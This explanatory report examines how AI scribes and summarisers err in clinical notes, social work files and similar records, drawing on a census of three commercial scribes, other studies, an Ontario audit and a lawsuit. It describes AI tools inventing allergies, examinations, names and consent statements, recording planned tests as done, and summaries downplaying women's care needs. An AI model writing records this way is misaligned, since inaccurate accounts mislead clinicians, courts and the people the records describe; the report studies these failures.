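The ulcer note shows that a generous rule can let in details the conversation doesn't support. The note gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions, although the doctor seems to have his chart open and the age may well be right. It records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, which means the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. Under Objective, it describes him as "Alert, in no acute distress". The second judge accepted that phrase as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the transcript takes or mentions any vital signs.

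The note also lists "Peptic ulcer disease", but the researchers' own table of tiers lists "likely PUD". The breath test hadn't come back, and no one had looked inside the man's stomach. The suspicion was reasonable, but the note should include "likely", because without it the suspicion reads as an established disease.

### Whose conclusion is it?

If the doctor never named the ulcer, it isn't obvious who diagnosed it. Augnito could reply that the doctor did. A doctor who tests for a bacterium that causes ulcers, stops a drug that causes them and prescribes one that treats them has made the suspicion fairly plain. On this reading, the software only inferred what the doctor already thought, as a good human scribe would.

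That defence covers the ulcer but not everything else in the note. The Plan also includes considering a referral to a gastroenterologist, and an endoscopy, if the symptoms persist. The doctor had only asked the patient to come back in four weeks, or sooner if things got worse. The second judge accepted the referral because clinical guidelines recommend it. It is probably good advice, but the software added it under the doctor's name. If the man's pain continued and nobody referred him, a lawyer could ask why the doctor had ignored the plan in the note.

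*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) gives an example of a misleading inference. A patient comes in with a cough, and after some questions about appetite, swallowing and urination, the doctor diagnoses diabetes insipidus, a disorder that makes people pass large amounts of urine. The AI summary adds that the cough is "likely a secondary symptom" of the underlying condition, though the doctor never connected the two. A clinician who read this plausible explanation might stop looking for a separate cause and miss a lung problem. The word "likely" doesn't fix this, because it indicates a level of confidence but not whose it was.

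A middle position is to allow "light synthesis", as the instructions for an LLM judge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) do. This means a conclusion that follows directly from stated facts and that a clinician reading the note would also reach. For instance, a note may specify a COVID vaccine when a patient mentions "the vaccine" and the context makes clear which one. The ulcer would be a harder case under this rule. Other conditions, such as an inflamed stomach lining, can cause the same pain, so the diagnosis is likely but doesn't follow directly.

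Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), applies a legal test close to the strict view. A scribe that only records, transcribes and summarises is not a medical device, provided it adds no clinical content that the professional didn't explicitly state. A scribe that generates diagnoses or clinical conclusions probably is one. If it is, its maker must register it before selling it, unless an exemption applies. A scribe designed to write notes like the ulcer note would probably count as a device. Checking for empty fields is administrative, so a company can add marked gaps without making its scribe a medical device.

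AI scribes often seem to go beyond what was established or what a professional would infer. According to the RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, users reported that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had given, although developers claimed to a TGA review that their products only summarise.

### Would a label settle it?

An obvious compromise is to let the software make the inference and label it as a suggestion. The Assessment in the ulcer note might then read:

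> No diagnosis stated during the visit. Doctor ordered a breath test for H. pylori, explaining that it can cause ulcers, and stopped ibuprofen. [Suggested by software, not stated by doctor: possible peptic ulcer disease; possible acid reflux. Signer to accept, change or delete.]

This meets most of Augnito's concerns, because the next clinician can see why the patient is on the drug and the doctor can quickly adopt the diagnosis. It also meets the main objection from those who favor a strict rule, because nobody could mistake the suggestion for something the doctor said.

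A product's label doesn't exempt it from regulation. The TGA disregards general disclaimers if a scribe suggests diagnoses. Software that only offers recommendations to a professional can be exempt from registration, but it must show how it arrived at them and meet other requirements for devices.

A bigger problem is that when the doctor clicks "accept", the brackets disappear and the filed note no longer shows that software proposed the diagnosis. A system could record where the diagnosis came from, but that would lengthen the note and many readers wouldn't care. It matters more that the system doesn't file a suggestion as a diagnosis when the doctor hasn't responded to it, since that would make the label nearly useless.

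In medicine, labelling an inference as a suggestion probably settles most of the dispute. The next clinician mainly wants to know whether the patient has an ulcer, and a correct suggestion is useful whoever made it. But a court reading a police report wants to know why the officer searched the car at the time, and even a clearly labelled suggestion may give the officer a reason they didn't have. The strict view therefore seems right for police reports, even when the inference would be accurate.

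### What a guess costs when the record lasts

Whether an AI should write something down, leave it out or ask also depends on how often people will use the record. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose an entry is true with probability *p*, and people will use the record *n* times. Each time someone relies on a false entry, it costs *a*. Each time someone needs a true entry that isn't there, it costs *m*. Asking the signer costs *q*, once, and for now the signer always answers correctly. The expected costs are:

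- Asserting the entry: *n*(1 − *p*)*a*
- Omitting it: *npm*
- Asking the signer: *q*

Let *p* be the probability that an entry is true, *a* the harm per use if it is false and asserted, and *m* the harm per use if it is true and omitted. Asserting the entry does less expected harm than omitting it when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pm*, which means when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *m*). The number of uses cancels out, so this threshold is the same whether people will use the record once or a hundred times.

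Now let *p* = 0.95, *a* = 10, *m* = 2 and *q* = 1, so that a false entry does five times as much harm as a missing one. The break-even point is 10/12, or about 0.83, and the entry is well above it at 0.95.

| Uses | Assert | Omit | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 38 | 1 |

If an entry will be used only once, roughly as a chat reply is, the best choice is to assert it and accept a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. After two uses, asking has the lowest expected loss, and by twenty uses the loss is lower by a factor of ten. Omitting the entry is never the best choice. On these numbers, an AI writing in a permanent record should ask more often rather than say less.

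For a drug allergy, by contrast, a wrong omission is worse than a wrong assertion, because a missed allergy can kill and a false one usually means a less suitable antibiotic. Suppose the caller in the penicillin example has only a 10% chance of being allergic, with *a* = 1 and *m* = 50. The expected harm per use is 0.9 if the record asserts the allergy and 5 if it omits it. This may be one reason why doubtful allergies are recorded as certain, because writing "Allergy: penicillin" is safer if the only alternative is to write nothing. Over twenty uses, though, the expected harm from asserting it adds up to 18, so asking a question, which counts as 1 on the same scale, would still be much better.

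### Where the calculation could go wrong

Signers don't always answer correctly. Suppose they get 1% of answers wrong and each wrong answer does as much harm as a false entry. In the first example, the total harm from asking is then 3 over twenty uses, still far less than from asserting. If they get 5% wrong, it is 11, slightly more than from asserting, so asking is worthwhile only if the signer is more reliable than the draft.

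Omissions may also do less lasting harm than the formula implies. A doctor who finds no allergy entry will often ask the patient and fill it in. If that happens at the first use, the omission's total harm is 1.9, however long the record lasts. A false entry can go on doing harm because it looks as if somebody has already asked. Over twenty uses, the total harm would then be 1.9 for silence and 10 for assertion, so the strict view does better than it does in the table. Asking still does the least harm, but only by a small margin.

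The probability is a weak point because somebody has to estimate it. If the software gives an entry a 95% probability and the true figure is 80%, it would wrongly choose to assert the entry, for a loss of 40 over twenty uses, when omitting it would give a loss of 32.

The most serious difficulty is that busy people ignore questions. Suppose signers answer only half of them and the software drops the entry when they don't answer. Asking would then produce a loss of 20 over twenty uses, twice the loss from asserting. Asking would match asserting only if signers answered about 76% of the questions. If the software instead kept the probable entry when nobody answered, the loss from asking would be 6. The default for unanswered questions therefore matters as much as the questions themselves. When an officer deletes one of Draft One's placeholders, the report leaves the entry out, which is the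 worse default in this example.

In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), Cohen, Shah and colleagues, who all work or worked for Amazon, compared AI drafts with clinicians' own notes for 3,000 real primary-care visits at US hospitals. They had a language model classify why each missing fact was absent from the draft. About a third of the missing facts were in the patient's existing chart. Another third were things like examination findings, which the doctor had seen or felt but never said aloud. The drafting model had dropped about 15%. A short question to the clinician could have recovered about 47% of the missing facts.

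In practice the questions recovered much less. With up to five questions per visit, the share of facts that the drafts captured rose only from 46.9% to 48.8%. The system could stop early when it found nothing worth asking, and it usually did. It averaged about one question per visit across runs that allowed one, three or five. Each question added about 1.6 points, so the total gain may be small more because the system rarely asked than because the answers added little. Questions helped more with billing codes, where the score rose from 31.4 to 44.3.

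About 9% of the questions made the result worse. The most common fault was asking about something already settled in the draft or transcript. Often the clinician's answer added nothing, but the software still rewrote the text and introduced a mistake. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such systems need to learn when not to ask and when to leave the draft alone.

Their clinician was also simulated, by the same language model that wrote the drafts and the questions. The model had access to the finished note, so it usually had the right answer, and it never got tired or skipped a question. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real clinician may be mistaken or unwilling to answer, and they didn't measure how long the questions would take. Their results are therefore closer to a best case. Encouragingly, simple questions with a yes-or-no or one-fact answer produced nearly all of the benefit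 for notes, though not for billing codes.

If signers will answer only a few questions, the software should ask about entries that people will use often and that would do harm if wrong, such as an allergy or a diagnosis. It should not ask about the condition of Mike's driving licence, because a placeholder about that makes the placeholder about his speed easier to skip.

Asking also requires somebody who knows the answer. The doctor can report how the abdomen felt, but only the caller can say what happened with the penicillin, and she may not remember. Answering the question then takes a phone call, or perhaps an allergy test. When an agent logs work it did overnight, there may be nobody to ask. If nobody can answer, the best remaining choice is to state the doubt in the entry, which helps only if the people and programs that reuse the entry include the doubt too.

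## How often AI-written clinical notes are wrong, and how

Published estimates of AI scribe errors range from errors in about one sentence in seventy to errors in nearly every note. Much of that gap comes from how researchers count. The most detailed count so far is by Fox and colleagues, who ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 and kept only the errors that survived a hostile review.

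### A census of three scribes

The researchers' census covers 142 consultations, none with a real patient, from which three unnamed AI scribes wrote 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, clinicians in UK primary care talked to actors. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and planted details in 30 of them that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each consultation, using two templates. Scribes B and C received audio.

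Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 then compared each note with its transcript twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The passes were designed to miss as little as possible, and they produced 13,678 possible errors. The model rated 5,898 of these important enough to pursue.

Next, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed all 5,898 possible errors. Both had the full note and transcript, and were told to reject a possible error if they could defend the note at all, for instance as a fair paraphrase or a justified inference. When they disagreed, a third model decided. Only 618 findings survived, about one in ten. Claude Opus 5 rejected 90.6% of the possible errors, more than GPT-5.5 did, even though it had proposed them.

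The researchers found at least one surviving error in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but Scribe A can't be fairly compared with the others because it never had to recognize speech. The planted details didn't inflate the total, since the share would have been about 37% without the 40 invented consultations.

The 618 findings include duplicates, because the same mistake could turn up in several passes. One method of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors, and another gives between 352 and 529. Counting notes with errors, instead of individual findings, avoids the duplication.

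None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. They don't offer this as the rate for a scribe connected to a records system. Such a scribe might still get some names and dates wrong, and might make new mistakes when the record and the conversation conflict.

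### The clinicians' checks

Because models both produced the findings and judged them, two clinicians checked samples of the results. Fox, a physician, reviewed 21 of the surviving findings mixed with nine that the models had rejected, without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. A clinician with no other part in the study reviewed 12 more and upheld them all.

This is good evidence that few of the 618 are false alarms, but it is weaker than it seems because the two clinicians also upheld all 13 of the rejected items they saw. Between them, they turned down only one item out of 46. The strict instructions may have excluded many genuine errors, or clinicians may tend to say yes when shown a flagged error and asked whether it is real. The checks can't distinguish between these explanations.

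Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They published their prompts and the transcript passage behind each finding but withheld the notes, partly because of the vendors' terms. Readers can therefore see what the doctor and patient said but have to rely on the researchers for what the scribe wrote.

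### What the scribes got wrong

The researchers sorted most of the findings into 17 groups. The table shows the five largest and three smaller ones that matter to anyone relying on a record.

| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Diagnosis that the clinician stated, missing from the note | 53 | 22 | A |
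| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into calendar dates | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Patient's account in a remote consultation written as an examination | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | A, C |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A, B |

Some of the medication errors look like misheard names. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but her medication list showed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Both replacements are real drugs, so a spellchecker wouldn't catch them. In another consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose.

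In the worst case, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. Scribe B wrote down an aspirin allergy, which nothing audible in the recording supported. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, and this entry could lead them to withhold it. The error is similar to the one in the penicillin example, though that caller had at least mentioned an allergy. Other notes recorded a new prescription but no allergy status, even though the doctor had asked about allergies and the patient had answered.

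The scribes invented details of some patients' identities. One patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The scribe could easily have marked the gap with something like "[name not audible]". The researchers didn't count how often the scribes left such gaps, so we can't calculate from the census what share of unknowns the scribes filled with inventions.

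The date errors are mostly milder. A patient said the pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the date as August 9, 2026, the day before the researchers ran the recording. In a real clinic, a scribe would know the date of the visit, so subtracting a day might give the right date. But readers are unlikely to question a precise date, because it looks like careful work. In a different group of findings, a note gave "last December" a year that contradicted the patient's stated age.

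Scribe A often left out a diagnosis that the doctor had given aloud. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice. This is a different omission from the one some critics of strict notes worry about, in which a scribe leaves out what the doctor thought but didn't say.

### Examinations that never happened

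Scribes B and C included examination findings in their notes of telephone consultations, even though the clinicians couldn't physically examine the patients. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The description of the rash may well have been accurate, since it came from the patient. But in SOAP terms, the scribe put it under Objective when it belonged under Subjective, so the next clinician would think that a professional had seen the rash. Scribe C similarly entered a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the measured vital signs, and also changed it from 37°C to 13.7°C. The wrong number is less dangerous than the wrong placement because a reader would notice that 13.7°C is impossible.

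These 42 findings come from ten consultations and probably reflect about 13 distinct errors. The researchers had no reliable list of which other consultations were remote, so they can't say how often notes of telephone calls include an invented examination.

### Plans and options that became facts

One doctor said that reception would try to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but according to the note, the clinic had performed it that day. A later reader might waste time looking for the result, or assume that it was normal because nobody had acted on it. In another consultation, a doctor discussed choosing between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

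These are cases of certainty inflation, in which the note records a possibility or an intention from the transcript as an event. The researchers graded 44 of the 46 findings in these two groups as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety.

The retracted treatment came from a single consultation. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same mistake. Several passes caught these errors, so the two mistakes account for 11 findings. We can't establish how common the problem is from one consultation, but Fox and colleagues couldn't fit it into any published classification of scribe errors. People often correct themselves when they talk, so this is probably not the only example.

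In all these cases, somebody did say the words, such as "ECG" and "thumb spica". A check that only looked for each of the note's items in the transcript would pass every case.

### How the standard of review changes the count

Fox and colleagues compared a strict and a lenient instruction on 1,295 possible errors from 115 of these notes, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. They also had strict verdicts on the same notes from GPT-5.5 and the full panel, and they counted the notes that had at least one error under each standard.

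| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the possible errors | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So for the same notes, the reported share with errors can be "about a quarter" or "nearly all". Even under the strict instruction, using GPT-5.5 alone as the judge instead of Claude Opus 5 doubled the share of notes found to contain an error. Using two judges and a tiebreak made almost no difference to the totals.

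Under one instruction, 27.8% of notes had a mistake that a determined defender couldn't explain away, while under the other, 96.5% had something a careful colleague would want fixed, however small. Both figures can be true of the same notes, and the generous review kept every error that the full strict panel had kept. The first figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether a scribe is dangerous, and the second to one planning how much time doctors will need for editing.

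Error rates in vendors' own studies also depend on how the notes are judged, as in the experiment at Augnito with literal and generous judges. In a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the vendor whose scribe they tested, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, but clinicians reviewing the notes unaided found errors in only 6.2%. Fox and colleagues cite this gap as a reason for caution about their own clinicians' verdicts.

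A strict standard also changes which kinds of error appear common. The census panel upheld 32.2% of the possible wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of the possible fabrications, because a judge can settle these by checking the transcript. It upheld only 6.1% of the possible omissions, because a defender can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't important enough to include. The rate was lowest, at 4.5%, for plans recorded as if they had already been carried out, so the census probably undercounts these errors.

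Some of the rejected omissions also depended on what counts as "missing". When the researchers had a model review 40 of them, it attributed ten rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. By that rule, an allergy mentioned in passing in the patient's history would count as recorded, even though a doctor who looked only at the allergy list wouldn't find it.

### Other studies, other units

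Researchers who used human reviewers have generally found more omissions. In Biro's study, a researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read scripts of 11 real visits aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then found 127 errors in the 44 drafts, about three per draft. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits from a laptop to five scribes on a mobile phone and graded each note against a list of the case's key elements.

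In a larger study with ties to a vendor, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. The evidence closest to everyday practice comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026). Physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for real visits during July and August 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts.

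| Study | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro | Draft notes | Errors in 70% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Key elements of a note | Errors in 26.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | Fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences; omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor | Draft notes | Omissions in 18%, fabrications in 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes | At least one confirmed error in 31.3% |

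Fox and colleagues, the source for the Anderson and Asgari results, warn against comparing rates with different units. Suppose 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, and a note has 30 sentences. If the fabrications fall at random, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower that figure. Still, the same software could have fabrications in 1.47% of sentences and in about one note in three, and a vendor will naturally prefer to quote the rate per sentence.

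The most common kind of error also varies between studies. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors that Anderson and colleagues found, but only 23.1% of the findings in the census. The same people reviewed both of Biro's products, yet omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. The products therefore differ, as well as the standards used to judge them. Fox and colleagues argue that their low figure comes mainly from their strict panel, and the rejection rates above support this.

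Two of the studies can be compared directly because both counted the share of notes with an omission, which was 18% in Taylor and 15.4% in the census. Taylor relied on physicians' memories of their own patients, while the census used models to read transcripts of simulated visits. Roughly one note in six seems a reasonable working figure for the share with an omission that somebody would defend as important, though both methods are more likely to miss omissions than to report ones that aren't there.

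Some omissions happen because the scribe works only from audio. If a patient holds up a box of tablets and says "these ones", the recording doesn't include the drug's name. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Menz and colleagues with simulated medication histories, in which adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

Researchers have no agreed method for these studies, which makes the results harder to compare. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found that none of the studies used an established, published framework for validating a scribe. None included the patient's perspective either, although a patient can often spot a wrong diagnosis or a missing allergy.

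### How serious the errors are

Taylor's study is the most useful one for judging harm because the physicians rated how much each error could hurt the patient if nobody corrected it. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. Most of the errors they found were mild or moderate, such as listing an anxiety medicine that belonged to the patient's spouse. But 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that risked serious harm. One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the doctor's plan. A third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

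The 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with the scribe during the two months. If the same rate held across all the notes, about 400 drafts had an error of this kind before anyone edited them.

That estimate could be off in either direction. The physicians volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer drafts than the 20 they had agreed to. They typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and didn't compare it systematically with a transcript, so they could easily have overlooked an omission if they had forgotten the detail themselves. But they knew their patients and could judge whether a missing detail mattered, which a model working from a transcript often can't. The pilot also used a 2024 version of the scribe.

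The census has a much higher share of serious errors. A model using a written clinical scale graded 476 of the 617 findings (77%) as critical. The share is this high mostly because earlier stages had already removed thousands of possible errors that looked minor, so it can't be used as an estimate of how many scribe errors overall are dangerous.

### Comparisons with human notes

Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, and the census had no human notes for comparison. In the largest comparison, the Veterans Health Administration study, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standardised primary-care cases to 11 scribe products and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were written by AI, scored them on a modified version of the PDQI-9, a scale for the quality of clinical notes. According to Fox and colleagues, the AI notes scored lower than the human ones on every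 part of the scale.

This is probably the best evidence that AI drafts are worse than human notes, because the study was large and its raters were blinded. But it used only five cases, and we can't tell from a quality score what went wrong or whether it would have harmed anyone.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm and colleagues, 2025), a vendor's study, evaluated Suki's AI scribe on 97 visits in five specialties. For each visit, a specialist also wrote a note from the recording, and two clinical experts scored both notes. According to Fox and colleagues, the raters flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes.

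The 20% hallucination rate in the specialists' notes is more surprising than the AI scribe's 31%. Physicians may write down things that nobody said, out of habit or because a standard note usually includes them. Or the raters may have counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations. The specialists also hadn't met the patients, which may have made their notes worse than usual. The scribe's 31% sounds less alarming next to 20%. The 11-point gap is a better measure of the scribe than either rate, although the company had an interest in keeping it small.

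A smaller trial found the reverse. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 for quality, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes of the same appointments. The AI notes did better mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but they scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With only 18 pairs, neither difference means much. Still, a note can gain more points for good organisation than it loses for a false statement, even though the false statement usually matters more in a permanent record.

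There is strong evidence that AI drafts often contain errors, and moderate evidence that they contain more errors than doctors' own notes. These comparisons don't show whether patients are worse off once a doctor has corrected the draft.

### Ontario's tests of 20 vendors

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports the results of tests that Ontario's government ran on AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the notes with the conversations. Each of the 20 approved vendors had produced notes with at least one kind of inaccuracy.

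AI scribes from twelve vendors recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine added content that nobody had mentioned, including blood tests and a referral for therapy. Some notes included "no masses found", though nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A reader would take that as the result of an examination.

The most common fault was missing key details about patients' mental health, which 17 of the 20 scribes did in at least one of the two tests. This is easy to overlook because the audit's chart shows only the six that did so in both. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarizes a meeting where the auditor general spoke, repeats that lower figure.

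These figures are shares of vendors, not of notes, so they don't mean that 60% of Ontario's notes contain the wrong drug. With only two recordings, a single drug name that was hard to hear could have caused all twelve vendors' errors. The test may also have been too easy. Vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but the auditor general points out that they could have processed a recording several times. A vendor could then have submitted its best attempt.

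Accuracy had little effect on which vendors were approved. It counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and since there was no minimum, a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

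Critics objected that the tests were out of date. Will Falk, a health care consultant in Toronto, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). Participants at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting also noted that the software changes quickly, though they dated the findings to tools in use up to the summer of 2025.

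This is a fair objection to using the audit to measure today's scribes, but a weaker reason to think the problem has gone away. Falk himself said that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. The products in the census, which were current in the summer of 2026, also replaced drugs with similar-sounding ones and recorded examinations that nobody had carried out. They may do so less often than the 2024 versions did, but no study has run the old and new versions on the same recordings, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

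### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

A California lawsuit alleges that an AI scribe called Abridge added false statements about consent to patients' charts. According to de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Jose Saucedo says he learned from his notes that Abridge had recorded his appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025. The complaint alleges that the software automatically wrote that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", when nobody had told them about it.

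California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in late November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes it as one of the first known cases against a health system over an ambient scribe. Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and seeks corrections to their records as well as damages. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. A court would still have to test these allegations.

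If they are true, the cause was probably not a misheard word. Software that adds a consent statement to every chart does so whatever was said in the visit, so the statement is false whenever the clinician forgets to ask. The census has a related case, in which a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the advice had been given during this visit. But a scribe has to misread a conversation to make that mistake, while an automatic consent statement can repeat the same error thousands of times.

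A busy signer also has little reason to read the sentence closely, since it looks like standard wording. It would also give the clinic evidence that the recording was lawful. The recording could show whether anybody had asked Saucedo. According to the complaint, the clinic told him that the file might stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion.

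## Errors in social work files, police reports and agents' logs

Social work files, police reports and agents' logs contain many of the same errors as clinical notes, but there is less evidence of how often they occur. The evidence comes mostly from interviews for social work, from a few incidents and one small test for policing, and from some well-documented failures for agents. Someone who was four when a social worker wrote their file also can't point out its errors the way a patient often can with a doctor's note.

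### What social workers found in their drafts

The main study of social work comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research institute where Parker works. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, the institute's researchers held 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most interviewees were social workers who used the tools, and the rest included managers who bought or evaluated them.

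One social worker found that a draft described someone as having symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker deleted this before filing the note. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the case in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar for people who work with children. The error is the same kind of fabrication as the aspirin allergy in the census of clinical scribes. In a social work file, it could count against a parent when a judge decides where a child should live.

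Other faults were less dramatic. Some drafts contained the wrong person's name. Others included remarks about the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed an account of how the parents' fights were distressing a child. Such remarks may be true, but they make the reason for the visit harder to find. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Bruff attributes this to models reproducing the language of their training data, which often isn't how social workers are taught to write about people.

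The same interviewees were mostly enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. A few were working close to normal office hours for the first time in years. Several said they paid more attention to families because they were no longer taking notes.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that a pilot in one team there had saved staff up to nine hours of administration a week. The service's children and families staff had been working about nine unpaid hours a week, so that would be a large gain. But the figure is the council's own, and Morgan mentioned no comparison group. About 300 of the 1,100 staff the council trained use the tool regularly, and they may be the people it suits best.

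Interviews can establish that an error happened but not how often such errors occur. People are also more likely to remember an invented suicide risk than a missing sentence. None of the social workers thought they had missed any errors that ended up in the official file, yet some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' files. Those colleagues presumably also thought they had caught every error. Bruff said it was hard to tell how common the errors are, because councils' evaluations tend to measure time saved rather than the quality of the records.

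The study also couldn't compare AI drafts with what social workers would have written themselves. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool might do as well as an overstretched social worker, or better. Someone who writes up a visit from memory three days later will also leave things out.

### Summaries that play down a woman's needs

Some errors show up only when files are compared. In *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took real care records for 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with only the person's gender changed, and had language models summarise both. A model that treated men and women alike should have described the same needs in much the same terms in both summaries.

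Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports that the experiment produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or an average of 48 for each person. The summaries came from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two models from 2019 included for comparison. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health and used more direct language than its summaries of women. It also played down women's needs more often than men's.

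In one pair of summaries described in Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, Gemma called her "independent" despite her limitations.

A social worker checking the second summary would probably approve it, because the woman may well have been independent in some ways and the summary may contain no false statements. The strict panel in the census of clinical scribes might have approved it too. A reviewer could see the difference only by comparing it with the summary of an otherwise identical man, which a council never has.

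Councils decide how much care to provide according to how much need they see, so a summary that makes a woman sound as if she is coping could get her fewer hours of help. Rickman measured the wording but not what anyone decided after reading it. A social worker who had met the woman might ignore the summary, but a manager approving the budget might have little else to read.

The result also can't be applied to every tool that councils use. Digital Health reported that nobody outside the councils could tell which models they were running, and a model from 2024 is old by now. The gap between Llama 3 and Gemma suggests that the bias is avoidable in AI summaries. A council could run the same swap on a tool before buying it.

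### Who depends on the file later

A social work file informs the next social worker, but the child it describes may also ask to see it as an adult. "It's a record of their life", Morgan told the webinar, "not just a social work record."

Someone who grew up in care may have no parent to ask why they left home or moved between foster families, so the file may be the only explanation they ever get. Morgan thinks AI helps because the notes are fuller than before, which is plausible, since a note typed late at night may leave out what the child said. But if the AI invented a remark about the mother's state of mind, that would be in the file too, and the adult reading it would have no memory to check it against.

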